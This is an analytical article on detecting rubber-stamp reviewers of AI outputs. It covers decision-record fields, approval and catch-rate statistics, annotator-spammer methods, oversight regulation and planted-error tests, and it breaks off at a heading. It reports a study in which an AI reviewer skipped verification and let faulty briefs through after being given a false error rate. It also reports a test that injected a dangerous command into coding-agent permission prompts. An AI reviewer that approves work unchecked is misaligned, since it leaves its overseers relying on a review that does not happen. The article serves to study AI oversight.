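# Detecting rubber-stamp reviewers of AI outputs from their decision records

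## What rubber-stamping is and what a decision record can show

Many organisations let an AI system act only after a reviewer, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, has approved its output. Rubber-stamping occurs when the reviewer keeps approving outputs without examining them enough for the decision to depend on whether they are sound. People downstream still rely on the review, but it no longer screens out unsound outputs. Nobody can watch a reviewer think, so managers and auditors who suspect rubber-stamping usually start from the decision record, which logs what came up for review, what the reviewer decided and when, and any edits, comments or reasons the reviewer gave.

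A refund case shows what such a log can hold. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) use it in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* to argue for an open standard for logging work that people and AI agents do together. Their company, Brightbeam AI, has drafted the standard. In the case, a supervisor assigns a refund to an AI agent, which looks up the order history and customer records, drafts a reply and proposes a credit. Because the credit exceeds a policy threshold, the agent asks for review. The reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and gives "goodwill adjustment" as the reason. The new amount crosses a second threshold, so another reviewer has to approve it. Once they do, a different agent issues the credit. Weeks later an auditor replays the whole sequence.

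Suppose the first reviewer had clicked "approve" six seconds after opening the case. The auditor would find a name, an item, two timestamps and a decision. That entry would fit a reviewer who had dealt with the same customer the day before and saw at once that the credit was fair just as well as one who had not read a draft in months. The same ambiguity arises wherever approval takes one click, for instance when a coding agent such as Claude Code needs permission to run a command.

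### Measuring whether decisions depend on soundness

An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have approved the output even if it had been faulty. Fast decisions and high approval rates are the usual grounds for suspicion, but neither makes an approval a rubber stamp. Nobody can tell for a single item whether the reviewer would have decided differently, but this can be measured over many items if someone knows which outputs were faulty.

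| | Reviewer rejects or corrects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty output** | Caught error | Missed error |
| **Sound output** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer's discrimination is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it is zero when the reviewer's decisions do not depend on whether the output is sound.

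Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI outputs are faulty, an error rate of 5%. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the faulty outputs (a catch rate of 80%) and wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 2%), so their discrimination is 78 percentage points. A second reviewer rejects 59 outputs at random without reading any. On average, about 3 of those are faulty and 56 are sound, so both rates are about 6% and discrimination is about zero. Both reviewers approved 941 outputs, so they have the same approval rate.

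Zero discrimination shows that the check is not working, but not why. A reviewer who approves everything unread scores zero, and so does one who reads every word but doesn't know enough to recognise a fault.

A flag is a rule that marks someone as a suspected rubber-stamper, such as "approves more than 99% of items in under ten seconds each". If a flag marks a careful reviewer, the error is called a false positive, to distinguish it from a false alarm, which is a mistake that a reviewer makes about one output.

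Catch rates also depend on which faults the reviewer faces. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works this out for software security, where one AI model may write code and another may check it. Let *b* be the probability that the AI makes an error on a given item, and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses that error. If the two fail independently once the item is fixed, the share of items on which an error slips past both is

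P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over items and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the items that trip up the AI are also the ones that trip up the reviewer. Multiplying the two average error rates leaves that last term out. Ghanem proposes estimating its effect with a ratio: the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults, divided by the miss rate on faults that someone planted independently. If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors but 50% of the AI's own, the ratio is 2.5, and a test with planted errors alone would make the reviewer look much better than the queue warrants. The idea has support from older experiments on people. Ghanem cites Knight and Leveson, who found that 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. For AI models that build, defend and test the same software, Ghanem treats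 the claim as a hypothesis still to be measured.

### Four situations that leave the same log

A reviewer may approve a long run of outputs because the AI is very accurate. If one output in a thousand is faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and a month of 500 items may well contain no fault to catch. This possibility weakens some well-known examples of supposed rubber-stamping. One is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers held the final decision but frequently followed the tool. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, presents this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. But officers who weighed each rating and found it reasonable would also have followed the tool frequently. Distinguishing deference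 from careful review would require knowing what the officers did when the rating was wrong.

A second possibility is that the reviewer has too little time. Someone who must clear 400 items in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, even a diligent reviewer cannot properly check every item. These approvals may carry no more information than a rubber-stamper's, but the cause is the workload, and a replacement would soon produce the same log. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) describes this time pressure in recruitment: companies bought ranking tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster, and tracked how quickly recruiters made decisions but never how they made them.

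Other reviewers see the fault and approve anyway, because they lack the authority to refuse or the information to justify refusing. The EDPS notes that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Its example of missing authority is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. A reviewer in that position can judge outputs very well and still show zero discrimination, because their judgement never affects the decision. Comments that object to an output the reviewer then approves would be evidence of this, but many logs have no place to record them.

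Finally, a competent reviewer may sample on purpose. Someone who opens one item in ten and catches 90% of the faults in those items will catch only 9% of faults overall, and their log will show nearly instant approvals for nine items in ten. Sampling can reveal that the AI has got worse, though it lets most individual faults through. The reviewer is doing the job well if the policy is to spot-check, but is rubber-stamping the unopened items if the organisation has told customers or regulators that someone reviews every item.

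### What each field of the record can establish

Logs vary widely in what they record. Shahid and colleagues observe that many tools save only the final text after a reviewer edits it, so nobody can later see what changed. They also observe that a deliberate refusal to decide can look the same as a timeout. The table lists the fields that a fuller record might include.

| Field | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
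|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's identity, training and authority | Who made the decision, and whether they had the formal power to refuse | Whether they felt free to use it |
| Time opened and time decided | The longest the reviewer can have spent on the item in that sitting | Whether they were reading during that time, or had read the item earlier |
| Evidence available | That a check against the source material was possible | Whether the reviewer opened it |
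| Evidence viewed | That the material was on the screen | Whether the reviewer read or understood it |
| Decision | Approval and override rates | Whether the decisions were right |
| Edits, saved as differences from the AI's draft | That the reviewer worked on the passages that changed | Whether the edit fixed a fault, and whether anyone checked the rest |
| Written reasons | That someone stated a ground for this particular case | Whether the reason drove the decision or came afterwards |
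| Abstention or escalation | That the reviewer declined to decide alone | Whether the case called for it |
| Judgement recorded before seeing the AI's answer | What the reviewer thought unaided, and how often the AI's answer changed it | Whether that first judgement was careful |

Timestamps can rule out a proper check more easily than they can confirm one. Four seconds, for example, is too short to read a long contract for the first time. A long review time is weak evidence of a proper check, because the reviewer may have left the item open while doing something else. Some systems log when an item joined the queue instead of when the reviewer opened it, so the recorded interval includes waiting time and isn't a useful upper limit on review time.

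Cryptographic signatures can mislead in a similar way. Under CHAP, a human approval becomes a signed decision that the signer cannot later disown, and each override includes the exact changes and a rationale. This record shows who approved what, which helps in a dispute, but it doesn't show whether the signer read the draft.

The judgement recorded in advance is probably the most informative field in the table, because it separates the reviewer's own view from the AI's suggestion. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer fails independently of the machine. If a reviewer's first judgement differs from the AI's answer in 15% of cases but the final decision follows the AI every time, the reviewer is clearly deferring, although that might still be wise if the AI is the better judge. The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the task from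 scratch, which removes much of the saving that led the organisation to use AI.

### Why regulators now ask for evidence of review

Until recently, a company could say that a person made the final decision without having to prove it. Colorado has gone furthest in asking for proof. Its law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers tools that "materially influence" decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The state's attorney general adopted the implementing rules on 19 November 2026. According to Staney, who quotes the adopted text, the rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced the decision if the company looked at it before or while deciding. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise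 to do so. Evidence that the company decided against the AI's output also counts.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

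As of early December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not final, and enforcement was on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. According to the National Law Review, the court issued the stay on 27 April 2026, and many of xAI's claims are now moot because the earlier Colorado law has been replaced. The presumption only determines whether the law covers a tool, so a company that can document real review may avoid all of the law's duties.

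California's rules, which start on the same day, create a similar incentive. They apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A tool does not count as doing so if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

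In Europe, the EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions instead of serving as a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. These definitions come close to requiring discrimination above zero, though the EDPS paper disclaims any legal interpretation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does impose a legal duty on providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) states that the Act's high-risk obligations have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed postponing them, so anyone planning around that date should check the current text of the Act.

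There is no agreed way to measure oversight. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications and found no shared metrics. The studies often mentioned human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what power to overrule. The closest thing to a published list of indicators comes from Colorado's drafting process. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two alternative tests of an AI output's influence. One was based on whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the AI's output, and allowed an independent judgement recorded beforehand as rebuttal evidence. The other gave more weight to how much other information the decision-maker analysed and whether they had the expertise and authority to act on it. Neither listed the time available, which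 the adopted rules include.

The law also gives people a right to request human review after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a law firm's summary, the reviewer must consider primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. For these reviews, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the timestamps, the evidence available, the decision and a written justification. The evidence "available" to the reviewer is easier to document than the evidence the reviewer opened.

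Most of these indicators describe conditions that make a real check possible, but a reviewer can have time, training, authority and a full file and still not check the output. The August draft includes one indicator drawn from the decisions themselves: an override that fully reverses the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". That test would fail badly in an approval queue, because the reviewer who rejected 59 outputs at random would be credited with 59 meaningful reviews, even though about 56 of them blocked a sound output.

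## What approval and override rates can reveal in theory

The approval rate is the easiest figure to compute from a decision record. It depends on the AI error rate (*e*), the reviewer's catch rate (*c*) and their false-alarm rate (*f*). A share 1 − e of outputs is sound, and the reviewer approves all of these except the false alarms. The rest are faulty, and the reviewer approves the ones that slip past. So the approval rate is

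A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

The log contains A but none of the other three quantities, and one equation can't fix three unknowns.

Take an AI that is wrong 3% of the time and a careful reviewer who catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs. This reviewer approves 96.6% of items. So does a colleague who rejects 3.4% of items at random, and who therefore catches only about 3.4% of the faults. Other combinations give the same approval rate too:

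| AI error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate | Missed errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 1% | 96.6% | 6 |
| 3% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 96.6% | 29 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.1% | 96.6% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 3.3% | 96.6% | 0.2 |

Rearranging the formula makes the problem clearer. The share of items that the reviewer rejects is

1 − A = f + e(c − f)

and c − f is the reviewer's discrimination. Since e multiplies it, discrimination hardly affects the rejection rate when the AI is good. At an error rate of 3%, the gap between a useless reviewer and a perfect one is worth at most three percentage points of rejections, and ordinary differences in fussiness can easily hide that. A reviewer who knows the expected rejection rate can also meet it by rejecting items at random.

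Measuring the AI's error rate, e, separately still leaves two unknowns, the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. If e is 3% and the reviewer approves 96.6% of outputs, the catch rate could be anything from 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. But knowing e does limit how high the catch rate can be. Each caught fault is a rejected output, so the catch rate is at most (1 − A)/e, where A is the approval rate. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and a reviewer rejects 0.3% of its outputs, that reviewer catches at most a tenth of the faults. A very high approval rate can therefore show that a reviewer's catch rate is low, but no realistic approval rate is enough to show that it is high.

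### Long runs of approvals

Ghanem offers a rule based on this ceiling: an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. How far to trust the rule depends on how many items the operator has seen. If faults arrive independently, the chance that a reviewer approves *k* items in a row is A to the power *k*. For the careful reviewer above, this falls below 5% at 88 items. If the AI really is wrong 3% of the time, a run of 88 approvals is therefore mild evidence of a problem.

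If the AI's error rate falls tenfold to 0.3% and the reviewer's false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the same care produces an approval rate of 99.66%. It then takes about 880 straight approvals for the probability of such a run to fall to 5%, while a run of 88 has a 74% chance. Even after 500 items, this reviewer has an 18% chance of never having overridden anything, in which case Ghanem's rule would wrongly classify them as a rubber-stamper. Dividing 3 by the rejection rate expected from a careful reviewer gives a quick estimate of these thresholds.

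An unbroken run of approvals is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when the AI makes many errors and the reviewer has handled many outputs. If a reviewer approves 1,000 outputs in a row, their rejection rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, that reviewer can't be catching much more than 10% of its errors.

The AI's error rate has to come from a source other than the reviewer's own rejections. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches nothing will make the AI look perfect and their own record look normal. Errors also often cluster, for example when a software update breaks something for a week. This leaves longer error-free stretches between clusters, so a careful reviewer will produce long runs of approvals more often than the arithmetic predicts.

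### Testing many reviewers at once

A 5% risk of accusing a careful reviewer is harder to tolerate when the test is repeated, as it is in most monitoring systems. If a company applies the 88-approval rule to one batch of 88 items from each of 100 careful reviewers, it should expect to flag about five of them. If it repeats the test on a fresh batch every month, each careful reviewer has about a 45% chance of being flagged at least once within the year.

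Searching the whole log for a suspicious run is even worse, because the careful reviewer has roughly an 84% chance of approving 88 items in a row somewhere in 1,000.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 reviewers and 12 monthly batches, there are 1,200 tests, and the threshold rises from 88 straight approvals to 295. With the better AI, it rises from about 880 to nearly 3,000, which may be more than a reviewer handles in a year. The correction wrongly flags fewer careful reviewers but misses more careless ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on how many reviewers are careless.

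Selecting the reviewers with the most extreme records also exaggerates how extreme they are. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, gives an example with AI drafts that applies to reviewers too. Suppose an AI is 80% reliable on every task, and someone audits ten drafts per task and labels a task "reliable" if at least nine pass. By luck alone, 37.6% of tasks get the label, and their measured reliability averages 93%. Using half of the drafts to choose the tasks and the other half to measure reliability removes the bias. For reviewers, this would mean using January's records to identify suspects and February's to judge them.

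### Giving reviewers the same items

More data of the same kind does not solve the basic problem, because a million decisions still yield only one approval rate. One solution is to plant errors among the outputs, since the correct decision on those is known. Another is to have several reviewers judge the same items without seeing each other's decisions.

Overlap helps because faults give careful reviewers a common reason to reject. Suppose two reviewers make unrelated mistakes once we fix whether an output is sound. Then the covariance of their rejections is

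Cov = e(1 − e) × D₁ × D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are their discriminations. If two copies of the careful reviewer each see the same 1,000 items, they should both reject about 19 of them. If one of the pair rejects at random, the two should agree on about one rejection. Their approval rates are identical in both cases.

With only two reviewers, you can't tell from a low covariance which one is at fault. A third reviewer lets you compare the first two by dividing the covariance between reviewers 1 and 3 by the covariance between reviewers 2 and 3. Everything cancels except D₁/D₂, so you can learn, for example, that one reviewer discriminates twice as well as the other without knowing any correct answers or even the AI error rate.

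Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the general method for patient records, where clinicians could disagree and nobody knew the true answer. It estimates every reviewer's error rates and every item's status together. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, set out the steps for yes-or-no labels. In an approval queue they would be:

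1. For each item, take the share of reviewers who rejected it as a first guess at the probability that it is faulty.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct. Average them to get the AI error rate, and use them as weights to compute each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Use the new rates and Bayes' theorem to recompute the probability that each item is faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

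Suppose three reviewers have the careful reviewer's rates and the AI error rate is 3%. If two of them reject an item and one approves it, the first guess is a 67% chance of a fault. The third step uses Bayes' theorem to raise that to 98%, because these reviewers rarely reject sound outputs and two of them are very unlikely to make that mistake on the same item. If only one rejects it, the estimate drops from 33% to 9%.

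The method needs at least three reviewers. It has to estimate the AI's error rate and two rates per reviewer, so with three reviewers there are seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no decisions can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide exactly seven independent values. Two reviewers provide only three independent values for five unknowns. In practice, each reviewer also sees only part of the queue, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes doubts about whether the data still determine a unique answer when many decisions are missing.

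### A score for reviewers who aren't looking

Raykar and Yu studied crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people small sums to label data and some of them answer at random. They define a "spammer" as someone whose labels are statistically independent of the true answers, which means the person has zero discrimination. Their spammer score is (α + β − 1)², where α is the share of positive cases a worker labels correctly and β is the same share for negative cases. If faults are the positive cases, α is the catch rate and β is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the score is discrimination squared. The careful reviewer scores 0.62 and the random one scores zero.

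Accuracy would be a much worse guide. At an AI error rate of 3%, someone who approves everything unread is right 97% of the time, and the careful reviewer 98.4%. One drawback of squaring is that it gives a high score to a reviewer who consistently rejects good outputs and approves bad ones. This is reasonable for labels, because you can flip the answers, but in an approval queue it is better to keep the sign.

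Raykar and Yu built an algorithm that starts by assuming each worker may be a spammer. It drops workers whose data don't overturn that assumption, then re-estimates the answers from the rest. In a simulation with 5 good workers, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, it identified almost 90% of the spammers. Running the Dawid–Skene method and marking as spammers all workers with discrimination within 0.05 of zero identified about 40%.

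Those results are probably too optimistic for reviewers of AI. Half of the simulated items were positive, so each worker saw about 50 cases of each kind. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time produces only three faults in 100 items. When Raykar and Yu made one class rare, simple majority voting recovered the true answers better than both more sophisticated methods, because there were too few examples to estimate anyone's rates. Even if we knew which items were faulty, an 80% catch rate estimated from 30 faults would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Getting 30 faults would require three people to review about 1,000 items if the AI's error rate is 3%, or 10,000 if it is 0.3%.

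Real spammers are also harder to find than simulated ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared common methods that filter out workers based on how they label. Most spammers' labels were distributed much like good workers' labels, and the spammers that the methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Many of the methods were about equally accurate at classifying spammers, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest workers who disagreed with the majority. Removing more people mostly made this problem worse, and the filters worked best when they removed very few. This is a serious concern for approval queues, where a reviewer who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who reads the outputs.

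### When every reviewer defers to the same AI

All of these methods assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent, given whether the output is sound. Reviewers of AI outputs are unusually likely to violate this assumption because they all see the same persuasive draft before deciding.

Suppose again that the AI is wrong 3% of the time, and that a third of its faults are glaring and the rest are subtle. Three reviewers skim, catching every glaring fault and no subtle ones. A fourth reads properly and catches everything. Because all three skimmers approve the outputs with subtle faults, the best-fitting Dawid–Skene estimate treats those outputs as sound. It puts the AI's error rate at 1% and each skimmer's catch rate at 100%, when the skimmers' true catch rate is 33%. The fourth reviewer also gets a catch rate of 100%, but ranks worst of the four because the estimate counts the subtle faults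 they caught as false alarms, giving them a false-alarm rate of 2%.

Deliberate collusion does similar damage. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes colluding workers as a particularly hard case for methods that rely on independence. Errors can also be correlated without collusion.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models that labeled the same items. Under a standard formula for the number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) for *k* judges with average correlation ρ, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one. *JABER* (2026) traces such overlap to shared model families, training data, prompts and evaluation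 criteria. Adding a second or third AI reviewer from the same developer may therefore do little to check the first.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that even highly accurate annotators can make correlated errors. It recommends designing for independence by keeping human annotators blind to other annotations, using models from different families with different prompts, and sorting the annotators into at least three groups whose errors are independent of each other. It also proposes a diagnostic test of the independence assumption. An approval queue can adopt only part of this. If the AI proposes a decision on a loan, the reviewer can decide before seeing the AI's answer. If the AI has written a 40-page report, the reviewer can't be blinded to it, because the report is what they have to review.

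Another option is to accept that the AI influences everyone and correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does this for crowd workers who may paste in a chatbot's answers. Ordinary peer scoring rewards workers for agreeing with each other, so two people copying the same chatbot score very well. The new method compares only questions on which the AI gave the same answer. A worker's score rises when their answer matches a peer's answer to the same question, and falls when it matches the peer's answer to a different question from that group. Someone who copies the AI or guesses matches equally often in both cases, so their score ends up near zero.

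The method suits approval queues because the organisation knows exactly what the AI proposed. It gives no credit for following the AI, and credits overrides to the extent that other reviewers independently make the same ones. Zhang and colleagues tested its assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model. After they allowed for the AI's answer, human answers were still more strongly correlated with each other than AI answers were, provided the AI's answer came from the same model the cheating workers used. Stricter assumptions did not hold. The method can therefore detect people who copy or guess on some of their items, but it can't reliably detect someone who does the work, forms a view and then sides with the AI anyway. It also gives no credit for a fault that only one reviewer notices.

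### Separating leniency from skill

Differences in approval rates are hard to interpret when reviewers get different work. A reviewer who handles routine refunds should approve more often than one who handles disputed refunds. If the organisation assigns cases at random, all reviewers face the same AI error rate on average, and any difference in approval rates comes from the reviewers.

Even when a difference in rates comes from the reviewers, it may reflect leniency instead of skill. A strict reviewer and a lenient one can be equally good at spotting faults but disagree about how much doubt justifies a rejection. To tell leniency from skill, you need to know what happened after approval. Between equally skilled reviewers, the stricter one should let fewer faults through. Suppose two reviewers are randomly assigned items. One rejects 3.4%, and complaints later reveal faults in 0.6% of all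 the items they handled. The other rejects 5%, and complaints reveal faults in 1.5%. The second reviewer must be worse at telling good outputs from bad, because strictness can't explain why they reject more items and still miss more faults.

The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu used this reasoning in a 2022 study of radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Standard analyses had attributed differences in diagnosis rates to different preferences about when to diagnose. Chan and colleagues also allowed for differences in skill, which they found explained a substantial part of the variation. They also found that less skilled radiologists had good reason to diagnose more readily, because they were less sure of their readings and missing a case of pneumonia is worse than diagnosing one falsely. Likewise, a reviewer can have a high override rate because they know they can't reliably tell good AI outputs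 from bad ones.

The best evidence on overrides of an algorithm comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of misconduct among released defendants, such as missing court or a new arrest, with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Using the same release rate keeps a judge's leniency from affecting the comparison.

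About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked. Yet the good and bad judges overrode at similar rates, at similar levels of predicted risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate could not have distinguished them.

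The judges often disagreed with the algorithm, so they were not rubber-stamping, but their record is strong evidence against treating overrides as proof of useful review. Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate from judges who released more people, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Audits of most AI queues could avoid this statistical workaround, since an auditor can usually read a rejected output to judge whether it was sound.

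### When it makes sense not to check

A reviewer may also stop checking because checking isn't worth the time. Lijo works out when this is rational by treating a check as a search. Suppose a fault, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average. Finding it costs R minutes of repair, and missing it costs L minutes later on. The first minute of checking has a chance of about e/κ of finding a fault, and each find saves L − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the AI error rate is above

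e† = κ / (L − R)

In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed. A sensible reviewer therefore skips the check when the AI's fault rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

Above the threshold, the reviewer keeps checking until the remaining chance of a fault falls to 0.85% and then stops. The best policy catches about 92% of faults when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 72% when the error rate is 3%, 15% when it is 1%, and none when it is below 0.85%. In this simple model, a good reviewer's catch rate should therefore fall as the AI improves. Lijo finds that the exact figures change under other assumptions about the search process.

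The calculation also depends on who bears the loss from mistakes. If the organisation loses 600 minutes to a missed fault but the reviewer bears only 60 of them, the reviewer's own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. If the AI is wrong one time in eleven, the reviewer would rationally approve its work unread, while the organisation would want a thorough check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a more general model, in which workers choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. Workers in the model switch abruptly between doing the task themselves, delegating with checks and delegating without them, and a tiny difference in verification skill can be enough to cause a switch. None of this requires laziness or misplaced trust, so a sudden drop in overrides may mean that the AI or the incentives changed slightly,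 in which case replacing the reviewer wouldn't help.

Before anyone stops checking, they need good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo's rule is that this takes about 3/e† audited outputs with no faults, which is 352 in the example. The same arithmetic applies to approval streaks, and the two are easy to confuse, but 352 straight approvals from a reviewer who wasn't reading are no evidence that the error rate is low. If real audits catch only 80% of faults, about 440 are needed.

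Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs written by other Claude models. Each brief had nine figures from company filings, and in some briefs one figure had been deliberately made wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

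When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer behaved roughly as the theory predicts, except that it rarely checked only some of the lines. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error, and said that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it had the true rate. The reviewer could spot the errors, and corrected one whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

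The experiment covers one model with its costs written into the prompt, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond. Still, it shows a weakness in comparing override rates with the AI's supposed error rate. The misled reviewer corrected three of the 12 wrong figures, an override rate of 7.5% across 40 briefs. A manager who also believed the AI was wrong 3% of the time would have thought the reviewer was, if anything, slightly too strict.

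## Experiments that plant errors for reviewers to find

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer stops.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from August, reports a large experiment of this kind. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the test environment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

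With a sample this large, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the setting raises more doubt than sampling error does. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, an AI classifier called auto mode that allows or blocks commands in the user's place, and the post announced that auto mode would become the default. The company therefore had an interest in a low figure for people. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked six that auto mode let through, so adding their decisions as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A gap this wide would remain even if the test were considerably biased toward auto mode.

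The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Developers protecting their own projects might look harder at a prompt, or they might be busier and look less. The post also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they refused about 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general, their discrimination was about 11 percentage points.

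Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. The difference may arise because people stop reading prompts after a while, or because those who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start. Randomly assigning the position of the planted command would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic does not mention doing this.

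### How many planted errors each reviewer needs

Planting one error per person measures how often a group catches errors, but not how much its members differ. The result would be about 13.6% whether every tester caught roughly one dangerous command in seven or one tester in seven caught all of them and the rest caught none. In the first case the prompts probably need redesigning, while in the second the company could look for more people like the good testers.

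One planted error isn't enough to classify an individual reviewer either. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss it one time in five. The table shows what happens with more planted errors, assuming that they are equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

| Planted errors | Flag the reviewer if they catch | Flagged at an 80% catch rate | Flagged at 50% | Flagged at 13.6% |
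|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 1 or fewer | 0.7% | 19% | 86% |
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 38% | 99% |
| 20 | 11 or fewer | 1.0% | 75% | over 99% |
| 30 | 18 or fewer | 1.0% | 90% | over 99% |

Planting five errors instead of one leaves the chance of flagging a very careless reviewer at 86% but cuts the chance of flagging a careful one from 20% to 0.7%. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewers are as careless as the average tester and the other 90 catch 80% of errors. Planting one error would flag about nine careless reviewers and 18 careful ones, so only a third of the flags would be correct, compared with about 93% if five errors were planted.

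Five planted errors are therefore enough to find reviewers who catch almost nothing, but the rule flags a reviewer who catches half only 19% of the time. Finding nine in ten of those reviewers takes about 30 planted errors each, or six months of planting at a rate of 1% for someone who reviews 500 items a month. As with approval streaks, repetition makes false flags more likely. A careful reviewer who faces a new five-error test every month has about an 8% chance of being flagged at least once within a year.

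A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only planted errors, so the test also needs items that the organisation knows to be sound, to measure the false-alarm rate.

### Peer reviewers miss most planted errors

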